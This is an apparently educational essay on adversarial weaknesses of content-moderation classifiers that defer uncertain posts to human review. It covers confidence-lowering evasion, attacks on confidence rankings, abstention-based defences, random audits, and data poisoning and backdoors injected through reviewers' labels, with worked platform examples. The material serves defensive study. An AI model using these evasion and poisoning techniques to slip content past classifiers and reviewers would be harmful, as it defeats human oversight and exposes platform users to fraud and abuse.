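Suppose the ticket fraudster's advert scores 0.6 and goes to a reviewer. She removes it, and her decision becomes a training label. If he rewords the advert so that it scores 0.03, it stays up and no reviewer labels it. Retraining won't help without a labelled example of the new wording, so he can use it again next week. Authors complain about wrongful removals, but a fraudster has no reason to complain about an advert that stays up. A cheated buyer may report it, but only after paying him.

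A review band makes evasion harder. With the costs of 10, 5 and 1, the band runs from 0.10 to 0.80. A classifier usually computes a score p from a raw output equal to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.9 at a score of 0.95 and 0 at 0.5. To get an advert from 0.95 to below 0.10, the fraudster has to lower the raw output by 5.1, compared with about 2.9 to reach 0.5. The band protects much less against an advert that starts at 0.3. The classifier already leans towards leaving that advert up, so only the band sends it to a reviewer, and lowering the raw output by 1.4 is enough to avoid review.

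### Attacks on the confidence ranking

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) tested an attack that never changes the classifier's label. They altered images slightly to lower the networks' confidence in correct predictions and raise it in incorrect ones. The main tests used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks. They measured the damage by averaging the error rate among accepted images over all levels of coverage, which is the share of images accepted.

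One network, ResNet50, labelled 76% of the images correctly with or without the attack. The best, random and worst orders in this table follow from that accuracy alone:

| Order in which the network accepts images | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Best possible, all mistakes last | 3.1% |
| ResNet50, no attack | 7.0% |
| ResNet50, pixels change by at most 0.05% of the brightness range | 14.2% |
| Random order | 24.0% |
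| ResNet50, pixels change by at most 5% | 45.7% |
| Worst possible, all mistakes first | 58.2% |

Under the strongest attack, an operator would have done better to ignore the confidence score and choose images for review at random.

The attacker in these tests saw only the target network's labels and used ten other networks to estimate how the target's confidence would change. Those ten had the same design as ResNet50, which probably explains why ResNet50 was affected most. For the other four networks, the average error rate rose from between 7% and 9% to between 30% and 36%. When the attacker had full knowledge of EfficientNet, one of those four, nearly all of the network's most confident 20% of answers were wrong, although its overall accuracy was still 78%.

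Ensembles and dropout gave limited protection. The average error rate of an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks rose from 6.4% to 38.1% when the attacker's networks had the same design, and to 29.1% when they had different designs.

One version of SelectiveNet, the network with a trained selection head, accepted 77.8% of the images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and got 0.67% of those wrong. Under an attacker with full knowledge, the error rate on accepted images was 8.29%. Per 10,000 images, accepted mistakes rose from 52 to 645. This is worse than the error rate suggests, because the network made only 646 mistakes in total under attack and the selection head let through practically all of them.

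These tests give the attacker more control than he would have on a platform. He alters every image, including those the classifier gets right, and needs to know the correct labels. A fraudster controls only his own adverts, but he knows they break the rules and needs only to raise the classifier's confidence that they don't. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a similar attacker, who wants a loan company to be very confident about approving certain applicants, whether or not they can repay. An operator who monitors accuracy would see no change, because the classifier's labels stay the same.

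The usual defence against small malicious changes is adversarial training. An algorithm searches for the most damaging change to each training example within a size limit, and the network learns from the altered examples. Galil and El-Yaniv found that the standard version gave no significant protection against their attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) benchmarked many adversarial training methods on image classifiers. Several made the network more accurate under attack but worsened its confidence ranking, so more of the remaining mistakes could pass without review.

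Sournac and colleagues propose training the confidence as well. Their network outputs an amount of evidence for each label, adds 1 to each amount, and divides each result by their total to get a probability. Evidence of 8 for "violation" and 0 for "no violation" gives a violation probability of 9/10. During training, the network learns to resist the input changes that distort these amounts most. Sournac and colleagues prove that if the logarithm of each amount (after adding 1) moves by no more than ρ, no probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, an advert scoring 0.3 could not fall below 0.245 and would stay in the review band. Training encourages a small ρ but can't guarantee one for a new advert. They report a better combination of accuracy and ranking than earlier methods, again on images.

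### Training the classifier and its abstentions together

How much a reject option hinders evasion depends on how often the operator is willing to abstain. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, began with an adversarially trained classifier that abstains on every image within a margin γ of its decision boundary. An attacker who can move an image by up to ε must push it across the boundary and past the margin on the other side. This is possible only if the image started within ε − γ of the boundary or was already on the wrong side. A wider margin therefore leaves fewer images open to attack, but it also makes the classifier abstain on more ordinary images.

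Their own method, CARL, trains one network to choose among the usual labels and an extra label, "abstain". For an altered image, the training penalty is low if the network gives a high probability to either the correct label or "abstain". The network can then learn where to abstain instead of using the same margin everywhere. Its results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Ordinary images: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Images on which an attack succeeds |
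|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no abstention | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Fixed margin | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| CARL | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Wider fixed margin | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, greater weight on attacks | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

An attack on a CARL network counts as successful if any of six methods gets a wrong label accepted. The researchers attacked the other three classifiers with only one method, so CARL's test was harder. The difference matters because the most successful single method against the first CARL network worked on only 22.3% of images.

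Abstention helped a great deal in these tests, but few platforms could review as much content as it would require. At the first CARL network's abstention rate, the imaginary platform would send 34,300 of its 100,000 daily posts to reviewers, who can read only 2,000. An attacker could still evade review with more than a quarter of the images.

CARL gives no penalty for abstaining on an altered image. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) also trains a classifier together with a separate rejection function, but it assigns a penalty c between 0 and 0.5 to every rejection and a penalty of 1 to every mistake. For each example, training counts the highest penalty an attacker could cause within a size limit on the change. With c = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 if the attacker can only force a rejection and 1 if he can get a wrong label accepted. Kato and colleagues also bound how far a smoothed version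 of this penalty can rise on new data. The bound covers only linear models, and it loosens as the permitted change or the number of features grows. They give no bound for neural networks, for which nobody can calculate the most damaging change exactly.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that when a classifier gains robustness by abstaining, it always performs worse on ordinary inputs. They keep the decision boundary fixed and enlarge the abstention region. The larger region includes some altered inputs that the classifier would have misclassified, which lowers the adversarial error. It also includes some ordinary inputs that the classifier would have classified correctly, which count as errors in the proof.

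The result follows almost directly from these definitions. If the imaginary platform widened its band by 1,000 posts, of which the classifier would have misjudged ten, this measure would count the other 990 as new errors. In practice, the platform would have 1,000 more posts to review, and reviewers might decide them all correctly. The proof also compares a smaller and a larger region around the same boundary, but joint training can move the boundary, which is how CARL could beat the fixed margin on both ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack.

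### Why detecting attacks is about as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a system allowed to reject altered inputs can withstand changes at most twice as large as a system that must classify every input could. Many researchers have hoped that a system could detect and reject altered inputs even if it can't classify them correctly.

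Suppose a detector can handle messages with up to ten changed characters. It labels the original message correctly, and it either labels each altered version correctly or rejects it. From this detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is right about every version with up to five changed characters:

1. Run the detector on the message. If it accepts the message, use its label.
2. If it rejects the message, search all the messages that differ from it by up to five characters until the detector accepts one, and use that label.

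The search always succeeds because the original message is among the candidates. Every candidate is within ten characters of the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that range, so the label is always right. The same argument works for any measure that behaves like a distance. It resembles the result that an error-correcting code able to detect ten errors can correct five.

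This construction shows what is possible if computing time is ignored. A message of 100 characters in an alphabet of 30 symbols has about 1.5 quadrillion versions with five changed characters. For images, the search is an optimisation problem that nobody can solve reliably for a neural network. So although the theorem gives an explicit recipe for the classifier, no one could run it on a platform's traffic.

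The recipe needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. If he is right, a claim to detect changes of a certain size should be as surprising as a claim to classify correctly under changes half that size. He checked 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One was reported to handle 75% of CIFAR-10 images under changes of size 2.9, while the best known classifier managed 30% at half that size. Most of the 14 had not been tested against attacks designed with the detector in mind. The argument about data is a judgement and not part of the proof, so the comparison casts doubt on such claims but does not refute them.

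The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that withstands five changed characters can be turned into a detector that withstands ten, by rejecting a message if any version within five characters would get a different label. So a reject option can roughly double the change an attacker needs, if the operator has enough computing power for the search and enough reviewers for the extra messages. But the proof requires changes to be measured by a mathematical distance, and Tramèr notes that the size of a patch stuck over part of a picture isn't one. The proof therefore doesn't cover a spammer who hides part of an explicit image behind a coloured rectangle.

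### Charging for the rejection of small changes

Tramèr's definition, like CARL's, counts the rejection of any altered input as a success, which can make a defence look much better than it is. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CCAT, an earlier method, on handwritten digits. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits, and for 75.5% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 in pixel brightness got a wrong label accepted. But for 99.3% of the digits, a change of 0.02 or less could make it abstain. On a platform whose classifier had the same weakness, an attacker could force almost any post into human review.

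Chen and colleagues make the penalty for rejecting an input depend on r, the size of the attacker's change to it. Rejecting an unaltered input carries a penalty of 1, the same as a mistake, and the penalty is lower for larger changes. In one version, it is 1 up to a chosen size and 0 above it. In another, it falls gradually as (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, where ε is the attacker's limit and t sets how fast it falls. With t = 2, the penalty for rejecting a change of a quarter of the limit is 0.56. The attacker chooses whichever outcome has the larger penalty, a mistake or a rejection.

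Their defence, CPR, searches the neighbourhood of each input for a point that the classifier would label differently, and abstains if it finds one. This table gives the average cost under attack as a percentage, where 100% means that the attacker can cause the full cost on every image. In the columns headed "charged", rejecting changes of up to 5% of the attacker's limit costs as much as a mistake:

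| Method | Digits, free | Digits, charged | CIFAR-10, free | CIFAR-10, charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 24.5% | 99.4% | 72.3% | 100% |
| TRADES (adversarial training) with a confidence threshold | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| TRADES with CPR | 13.3% | 13.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The attacks on digits used larger changes than the networks were trained on. When the changes to the CIFAR-10 photographs also reached twice the training limit, CPR's loss rose to 78.1%, compared with 84.9% for the confidence threshold. CPR did worse than the threshold in one setting, where changes to digits stayed within the training limit and the penalty for rejection was gradual, with t = 2. Its loss there was 13.0%, against 7.5% for the threshold, because CPR tends to reject inputs with large changes that other methods classify correctly.

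Despite CPR's advantage, an attacker could still cause the full penalty on more than two fifths of the photographs. The researchers also set CPR to reject about 5% of the ordinary photographs that the network classified correctly. On the imaginary platform, that would add nearly 5,000 reviews a day.

How heavily to penalize a classifier for sending an altered post to review depends on who altered it. Honest users make typing errors and compress their pictures, so reviewing every slightly altered post would waste time. But when an attacker supplies the image and is the only one who receives the decision, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) argue in *When Not to Classify* that nobody benefits from a correct label, and detecting the attack matters more. On a platform, a correct label does benefit other users, because the decision determines whether they see the post.

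### Tests on text

Nearly all this evidence comes from images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an invisible amount. An attacker can also alter text invisibly, for instance with look-alike letters from another alphabet, but only by replacing or inserting whole characters, so the figures for images don't carry over directly. No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often altered posts get past both a text moderation classifier and its review band, but two recent studies come close.

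*RedHerring Attack* (2025) examines text classifiers guarded by detectors that look for signs of tampering. In tests on four data sets with three detectors and four classifiers, its attack made the detectors unreliable while the classifiers' accuracy held steady or improved. The aim is to make people distrust the detector. If a platform sent every alarm to review, the attack would at first force text into human review. Evasion could follow if staff tired of false alarms and switched the detector off.

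*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) compares ways of making toxicity classifiers more robust to altered comments. Switching off a few of the network's internal components that the altered comments exploited worked best on one collection of comments, while adding altered examples to the training data worked best on another. Switching off components also lowered one model's accuracy on unaltered comments, by 1.67 percentage points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.88 points when 90% were.

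If the model's accuracy on each kind of comment doesn't depend on the mix, those two figures imply that it missed about 41 more of every 100 unaltered toxic comments and wrongly flagged about three fewer of every 100 harmless ones. On the imaginary platform, where 3.75% of posts break the rules, overall accuracy would rise by about one point even though many more violations would get through. An operator should therefore test such a fix on violations separately and check how many of the new misses would fall outside the review band.

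### Random audits

A random audit of automatic decisions is the main check on evasion that does not rely on the confidence score. A score of 0.03 gives a post no protection from it. If a share q of automatic decisions hide a violation, a sample of n contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the fraudster gets about 100 adverts a day past the imaginary platform's classifier, or 0.1% of its automatic decisions. The 500 daily checks include at least one of these adverts on about 39% of days and 97% of weeks. If reviewers miss one fake in ten, they catch at least one on about 36% of days and 96% of weeks.

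Reviewers can find one fake advert without recognising that it is part of a campaign. The classifier already misses 300 violations a day, so the audit finds about 11 a week without any attack. The fraudster's adverts raise that to about 14, which is within the normal variation, so the count alone would take three or four weeks to give convincing evidence of a rise. Reviewers may notice sooner if the extra adverts are all for the same concert. They can then search for similar adverts and label them, which gives the classifier the training examples it lacked.

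For a small campaign, the number of posts matters more than the rate. Each automatic decision has about a 1 in 197 chance of being checked, so a fraudster has to post about 136 adverts before the audit is more likely than not to have caught one. If ten adverts earn him enough, the audit has a 5% chance of catching any of them.

An operator can improve those odds by sampling risky categories more heavily. If adverts make up 5% of automatic decisions and get half of the checks, the audit would find about five of the 100 daily fakes each day instead of one every two days. But the rest of the platform would get about half as many checks as before, and the fraudster might switch to ordinary posts, so part of the sample has to be drawn at random from all automatic decisions. The operator also has to record each item's chance of selection, or it can't calculate the overall error rate from the results.

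### Secret and randomised thresholds

Keeping the threshold secret may not stop an attacker. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack worked without access to the target network, and the patterned frame that rerouted images in model cascades worked without knowledge of the threshold. An attacker who lowers a score well below any plausible threshold doesn't need to know its exact value.

The attacker can also learn from the platform's responses. Miller and colleagues cite work in which ten thousand or more queries to a commercial machine-learning service were enough to imitate its classifier closely, though they expect large networks to need far more. Those queries were random, and Miller and colleagues point out that the service should detect them easily because they look so unlike ordinary inputs. More realistic queries are harder to spot. Ten thousand posts in one day would be a tenth of the imaginary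 platform's traffic, but spread over 100 days and many accounts, they would be only 0.1% of daily traffic.

Miller and colleagues also suggest that rejecting an input may reveal less to an attacker than labelling it would. That advantage is smaller on a moderation platform, because a patient attacker can use delays and the notices that the Digital Services Act requires to learn roughly which posts the system decides by itself, even without seeing a score.

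A platform could instead vary the threshold at random, for example by drawing the lower threshold for each post uniformly between 0.05 and 0.15. With the costs of 10, 5 and 1, the best fixed threshold is 0.10, and randomising adds an expected cost per post of at most a sixteenth of the cost of a review. An advert scoring 0.08 would never be reviewed under the fixed threshold, but would be reviewed 30% of the time under the random one.

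But an advert scoring 0.12, which would always have gone to review, now escapes review 30% of the time. If the fraudster submits it three times, there is a 66% chance that at least one copy escapes. The platform can stop resubmission from improving his chances by using the same random draw for all near-identical posts, but then he can learn from the first copy how the system will treat the rest. Any advert scoring below 0.05 still escapes either way. Tramèr lists as an open question whether randomness can make classifiers more robust, and warns that randomised defences are notoriously hard to evaluate.

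A random audit gives even the lowest-scoring adverts some chance of review. The platform can announce the audit, since knowing that one post in 197 is checked doesn't help a fraudster work out which one.

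## Attacks on the labels that reviewers supply

When a reviewer removes a fake concert advert, the platform usually adds her decision to the classifier's training data. After the next round of training, similar adverts score higher, so the classifier removes some of them by itself. Other posts that it used to decide may now fall in the review band, and reviewers label those too. Researchers call this process active learning because the classifier's uncertainty determines which examples people label. It saves work, because labeling a hard post usually improves the classifier more than labeling an obvious one. But anyone who can get a post into the band can also add an example to the training data.

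Suppose an attacker submits 50 crafted posts among the imaginary platform's 100,000 in a day, and all 50 land in the review band. The band grows from 1,500 posts to 1,550, so the crafted posts make up 3.2% of it, about 65 times their 0.05% share of the traffic. Reviewers still have time for 450 random checks, so the crafted posts make up 2.5% of the day's 2,000 new labels.

How much those 50 labels matter depends on how the platform retrains its classifier and what the posts are about. If the platform adds each day's labels to a million old ones and trains on everything, the 50 labels are 0.005% of the training data. If it only adjusts the existing classifier to the latest labels, they are 2.5% of the data used for that update. If all 50 posts concern the same rare topic, their labels may be nearly all the training data on that topic.

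### Wrong labels, skewed samples and hidden patterns

The most obvious attack is to get reviewers to mislabel posts. A dealer in stolen phones might write about them as if they were houseplants. If reviewers approve his posts, the classifier learns to treat that wording as harmless. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) considers attackers with little or no access to the model, who must get their images selected for retraining and also mislead the people who label them.

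Correct labels can also do harm if the attacker changes which examples reviewers see. In the case of the abuse built around a neighbourhood's name, suppose that 200 posts a day mention the neighbourhood before the attack. Two of them fall in the review band, one of which is a violation, and the other 198 are harmless. The attacker then adds 50 abusive posts that contain the name and fall in the band. Reviewers correctly remove 51 of the 52 posts there, so 98% of the labels in the band are "violation", although 80% of all posts with the name are harmless. The random checks include only about one of the other 198 posts a day.

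Correct labels can't do this damage to a system that classifies a post only when all the rules consistent with its data agree. But an ordinary classifier learns one rule that fits its examples well, and that rule can easily come to rely on a name that appears in 51 violations and one harmless post.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker hides a pattern in posts that reviewers will label correctly. For example, he submits acceptable images with a faint texture that people don't notice. Reviewers approve them, and the classifier learns to associate the texture with acceptable content. He later adds the same texture to forbidden images so that the classifier will accept them.

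Spam filters provided early evidence of attacks through training data. Nelson and his co-authors showed in 2008 how an attacker could make a filter remove legitimate email. *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes a related test in which correctly labelled spam contained many words from ordinary messages. When such spam made up as little as 5% of the training data, the filter wrongly blocked a very large share of legitimate email. According to the practitioner's guide *Attacks against machine learning, an overview*, the most common form of data poisoning its author observes is polluting training data to shift a classifier's boundary. This observation is about classifiers in general and doesn't establish how often attackers work through a review queue.

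Attackers can also manipulate models that don't learn from reviewers' labels. The security company Kaspersky says on its site Securelist that one of its email models learns from the verdicts of another spam engine, so anyone who fools that engine could influence the model. Some systems also learn from unlabelled items, which people check even less. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) describes manipulating such a model with crafted examples amounting to 0.1% of the dataset.

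### Tests with correct labels

Miller, Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit uncertainty sampling, which always requests a label for the item closest to the classifier's boundary. *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014) had reported such an attack, but Miller, Hu and colleagues argue that it appears to depend on wrong labels. The earlier attack also assumes that the attacker knows the true distribution of the data. In the new test, the labels follow the best available rule. The attacker sees the labelled examples, the unlabelled pool and the current boundary, and adds one item to the pool before each selection. This attacker still knows a great deal, although Miller, Hu and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that attackers know the classifier exactly.

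They ran the test on artificial points with two features and on handwritten fives and sixes with 784 pixels each. In both cases, a linear classifier started with ten labelled examples and could request more from a pool of 190. They averaged the results over ten trials and compared several ways of choosing what to label:

| Selection rule | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most uncertain item | Best rule on the digits | Worst rule on the digits |
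| Random | Poor on the digits | Resists the attack, but ends less accurate than mixed rules on the points |
| Always the item with the highest expected benefit | Fast start, but a worse final boundary | Much the same |
| Mixture of highest benefit and most uncertain | All mixtures perform similarly | Error falls steadily with 75% highest benefit |

The "expected benefit" of a label is an estimate of how much that label would improve the classifier across all the data. Choosing items by expected benefit alone tended to pick many from one class. The mixture picks one of the two rules at random each time, so the attacker's item no longer gets a label in every round.

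On the artificial points, the attack kept the error rate higher for only about 15 labels. Once the boundary was nearly right, the attacker's correctly labelled items could help to refine it. The delay was much longer on the digits, but some of the crafted digits were a five and a six superimposed, and another classifier, trained on the full data set, labelled them. Miller and colleagues point out that people could refuse to label an item they can't classify. On a platform, reviewers could mark such a post "can't tell", and the system could leave it out of the training data, though this would also exclude some difficult posts from honest users.

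An attacker may need much less access if the platform builds its classifier on a public model. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, studied systems in which a public network turns each image into a list of features and a small classifier, trained on few examples, labels the image from those features. Their attacker knew the public network but neither the small classifier nor the selection rule. The attacker made barely visible changes to images of different classes so that the network gave them almost identical features. People labelled the images correctly, but the small classifier therefore received almost identical features with contradictory labels.

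In a test on STL-10, a collection of photographs, crafted images made up about one in eight of the pool. The system started with 20 labels and requested 500 more, all for crafted images. Random selection would have picked 12.6% of the crafted images. Accuracy was 34.7%, compared with 86.2% without the attack. Part of this loss comes from wasted labels, since the unattacked classifier had 500 useful ones. The damage was much smaller when the small classifier had two layers instead of one. The system still picked 86% of the crafted images, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 70.0%.

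Training the public network along with the small classifier eliminated the effect. But training both requires far more computing time and many more labelled examples, which a new system doesn't have. With a small data set, the larger network may just memorise the examples.

### Backdoors that pass through review

*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether uncertainty sampling makes backdoors more effective. The attacker can read the model's parameters and modify some of the incoming images, but can't change any labels. The attack succeeds if the retrained model puts an image with the hidden pattern in the class the attacker chose. The paper reports success rates of up to 94% when 0.5% to 1% of the pool carries the pattern.

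The researchers used small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). They began with a trained model and a pool of distorted images that it got wrong. The system then requested labels for 10% of the pool over ten rounds. With 1% of the pool crafted and the more effective of two patterns, selection by entropy and random selection compare as follows:

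| Images | Crafted images labelled, random | Crafted images labelled, entropy | Attack success, random | Attack success, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.4% | 73.6% | 19.9% | 48.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.1% | 79.7% | 21.6% | 34.2% |
| SVHN | 11.0% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 94.0% |

The 94% comes from the house numbers, where the attack already succeeded 84% of the time with random selection. Uncertainty sampling made more difference on CIFAR-10, where it more than doubled the success rate. Crafted images were 1% of that pool but about 7% of the newly labeled images. The success rates with random selection also show that it doesn't stop a backdoor when a few crafted images are enough to teach the pattern. The other pattern was much less effective, and its success rate on the house numbers never exceeded about 10%, roughly what chance would give with ten classes.

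The advantage over random selection disappeared when the attacker prepared the images on a different model, even one that differed only in its random starting point. Zhi and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy are uncertain about different images. An outsider who can't obtain a platform's parameters would therefore struggle to carry out this particular attack.

Both this study and the 2017 one test settings much simpler than platform moderation. Their systems request labels only for training, and the images or points in their pools have known correct answers. A platform has to review uncertain posts to decide what to do with them, its rules change, and it may already have millions of labels. The experiments support the claim that selecting items by uncertainty can favour crafted ones, but they can't be used to predict how much 50 posts would change a large content classifier.

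### Limiting the weight of suspect labels

A platform can't mix random and uncertain posts as freely as an experimenter can. If the imaginary platform used 1,000 of its 2,000 daily reviews for random checks, 550 of the 1,550 posts in the uncertain band would go unreviewed, and the random checks would find only about five mistakes. The platform can still train on a different mixture from the one it reviews by giving labels different weights.

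The 450 random checks represent 98,500 automatic decisions, so each label from a random check could count 219 times in training, and each label from the band once. The 50 crafted posts then have 0.05% of the total weight, the same as their share of the traffic. This requires no extra reviews but makes training less stable. A reviewer's mistake in a random check counts as much as 219 mistakes in the band, and on about 40% of days the checks contain no harmless post with the neighbourhood's name. The classifier also learns more slowly from the band, where most of the new scams may be. A smaller weight, such as 20, would be a compromise.

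The platform can also limit how many of the new labels come from one source. If it trains on at most two labels a day from any account, an attacker who sends all 50 posts from one account contributes only two labels, but he could get all 50 used by spreading them over 25 accounts. Unlike a cap on reviews, this limit doesn't delay anybody's post. But it wastes labels, because a local newspaper with ten doubtful posts a day would supply only two examples. A cap on labels from posts that share an unusual word would work even if the attacker used many accounts, but it would also slow down learning about a new slur.

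Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several selection rules, or combining them, so that an attacker can't prepare for a fixed one. Their failed transfer tests suggest that defenders could also select training examples with a private second model. This would require an additional training run and might select posts that are less useful to label. It probably wouldn't stop Müller and Böttinger's attack if both models used the same public network, because that attack didn't depend on the classifier built on top of the network.

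### Checking a classifier before it goes live

An operator can use a trusted test set to detect damage before a retrained classifier starts making decisions. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) explain in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* that if the original training data was clean, the operator can detect harmful additions by checking whether they reduce accuracy on clean examples. This is much harder if the poisoned examples were there from the beginning and nobody can identify a clean subset.

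A test set of 10,000 posts would take up the imaginary platform's review capacity for five days, and only about 20 of those posts would mention the neighbourhood. If the new classifier wrongly removed all 20, overall accuracy would fall by just 0.2 percentage points, which an operator could easily overlook. The operator is more likely to notice the problem by running the old and new classifiers on the same day's traffic and looking at the posts on which their decisions differ. Nearly 200 new removals that mention the same neighbourhood would stand out, and reviewers would have to read only a few of them.

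Neither check is likely to find a backdoor. In the tests by Zhi and colleagues, accuracy on images without the pattern did not fall, and the pattern may not appear in a clean test set or ordinary traffic until the attacker uses it.

Delaying retraining gives the operator time for these checks and gives authors time to complain about wrongful removals. If the platform held new labels for a week, it could look for clusters of similar posts and have a panel review some of them again. But the delay would also give new scams more time to spread. After reviewers caught the first advert, a fraudster who gets 100 a day past the classifier could get another 700 through before the classifier was trained on that example.

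Miller, Hu and colleagues note that an attacker without inside access would have to probe the system to find its boundary, and finish before the next label moves it. Less frequent retraining gives the attacker more time to do this because the boundary stays still for longer, but it also gives fewer chances to influence the classifier. An operator could set aside labels from suspicious clusters for a week and use the rest immediately, if it can reliably recognise such clusters.

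### Requesting labels with a margin for corruption

Balcan and colleagues extend their robustly reliable learner, which allows for a limited share of corrupted training data, to active learning. The operator first chooses the number of corrupted items that the system must tolerate. The system then goes through a pool of unlabelled items as follows:

1. Keep every classifier in the chosen family that has made no more than that number of mistakes on the labels received so far.
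2. If all of these classifiers agree on the next item, skip it. Otherwise, request its label.
3. After the last item, decide new posts only where all the remaining classifiers agree.

Within that limit, the learner's guarantee of correct decisions still holds, even if the attacker knows which items the system will ask about and corrupts only those. The limit applies to the whole pool, so the 50 crafted posts among 100,000 fall within it, even though they make up a much larger share of the labels.

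The protection requires many more labels. For a cut-off near the middle of a line and 100,000 evenly spread posts, the expected numbers are as follows, if no attack actually takes place:

| Corrupted posts tolerated | Labels requested | New posts left for review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 23 | 0.002% |
| 50 | about 800 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | about 9,800 | 2% |

Tolerating 50 corrupted posts would take less than half a day of the imaginary platform's reviews, and tolerating 1,000 would take about five days. These estimates are based on the number of labels, and the work may take longer because each answer can change which post needs a label next. If reviewers labeled a batch at the same time, they would label some posts that an earlier answer would have settled.

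With more features, the guarantee can soon require much more human review. For linear classifiers with nine features and evenly spread data, Balcan and colleagues calculate that a system that tolerates 1% corruption can still decide over 80% of inputs. If the remainder came close to 20%, the imaginary platform would have to send nearly 20,000 posts a day to reviewers who can read 2,000. With 784 features, as in the digit images, the same formula no longer guarantees that the system can decide any inputs.

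## Unequal deferral and misuse by the operator

A review band can serve some groups of users much worse than others even if nobody attacks it. The classifier may be confidently wrong about one group's posts, which then skip review, and needlessly unsure about another group's posts, which then have to wait for it. An operator can also deliberately make the classifier unsure about chosen people and present the resulting delay as caution.

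### Why abstaining more can help one group less

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five collections of images and text. On all five, the average accuracy on the decided items rose as the classifier abstained more. They also tracked the group with the lowest accuracy before any abstention, and its results varied:

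- On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour, accuracy for blond men fell.
- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to say whether one follows from the other, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% once the classifier abstained on half of all pairs. The next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.
- On 448,000 online comments, the worst group was toxic comments that mention a Christian identity. Their accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell, as did that of the worst groups in the bird photographs and chest X-rays.

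In each collection, the classifier had learned a shortcut. Most comments that mention Christianity are harmless, so the network learned to associate the mention itself with harmlessness and missed abuse that contained it. Only 2,446 of the 269,038 training comments were both toxic and about a Christian identity, too few to correct the error. Some of that abuse therefore goes unreviewed, even though its authors did nothing to evade the classifier.

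Jones and colleagues explain the results using the distribution of margins. An item's margin is the classifier's confidence if the classifier's label is right, and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Confident correct answers therefore lie far to the right of zero, confident mistakes far to the left, and unsure answers near zero. Raising the confidence threshold removes the items closest to zero first, on both sides.

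Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 comments, of which 100 are abuse aimed at a religion that it associates with harmless talk:

| | Wrong and confident | Wrong but unsure | Right but unsure | Right and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 abusive comments about the religion | 25 | 35 | 30 | 10 |
| 900 other comments | 10 | 50 | 210 | 630 |

If the classifier decides every comment, it is correct on 88% of them overall, 93% of the non-abusive comments and 40% of the abusive ones. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, its accuracy on the comments it still decides rises to 95% overall and 98% for non-abusive comments, but falls to 29% for abusive ones. It gets 25 of the 35 abusive comments it still decides wrong.

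Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, abstaining more often raises a group's accuracy if it started above 50% and lowers it if it started below. When the centre of the curve lies left of zero, on the side of wrong predictions, removing the predictions near zero leaves a growing proportion of mistakes.

Groups that start above 50% accuracy can still fall further behind. The researchers compared the classifiers with a hypothetical system that makes the same numbers of correct and incorrect decisions but abstains without regard to group. In the example, this system would correctly classify about 62% of the abusive comments it decides, more than twice the real figure. The actual classifiers did substantially worse than the hypothetical system on the groups they classified least accurately.

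These figures don't include the reviewers' corrections. If reviewers never err, they correct 35 mistakes about the abuse, which lowers its error rate from 60% to 25%. The error rate for the other comments falls from 6.7% to 1.1%. The gap in percentage points shrinks, but the error rate for the abuse goes from nine times that of the other comments to more than 22 times.

### Remedies that disagree

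Jones and colleagues reduced the disparity with a training method called group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest average loss. After this training, the groups had similar accuracies before the classifier abstained, and abstaining then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five collections. The method needs group labels for the training data, which a platform may not have or may not want to collect. On the online comments, two groups improved only slowly. Doubtful labels may explain this, because the pattern disappeared when the researchers left out comments that only 50% to 60% of annotators had called toxic.

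Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found the opposite on comments from the same source. After training with group DRO, the error rate rose as the classifier abstained more. Surana divided the comments by eight identities instead of one and used a smaller network, so it is still unclear from the two studies when the method works.

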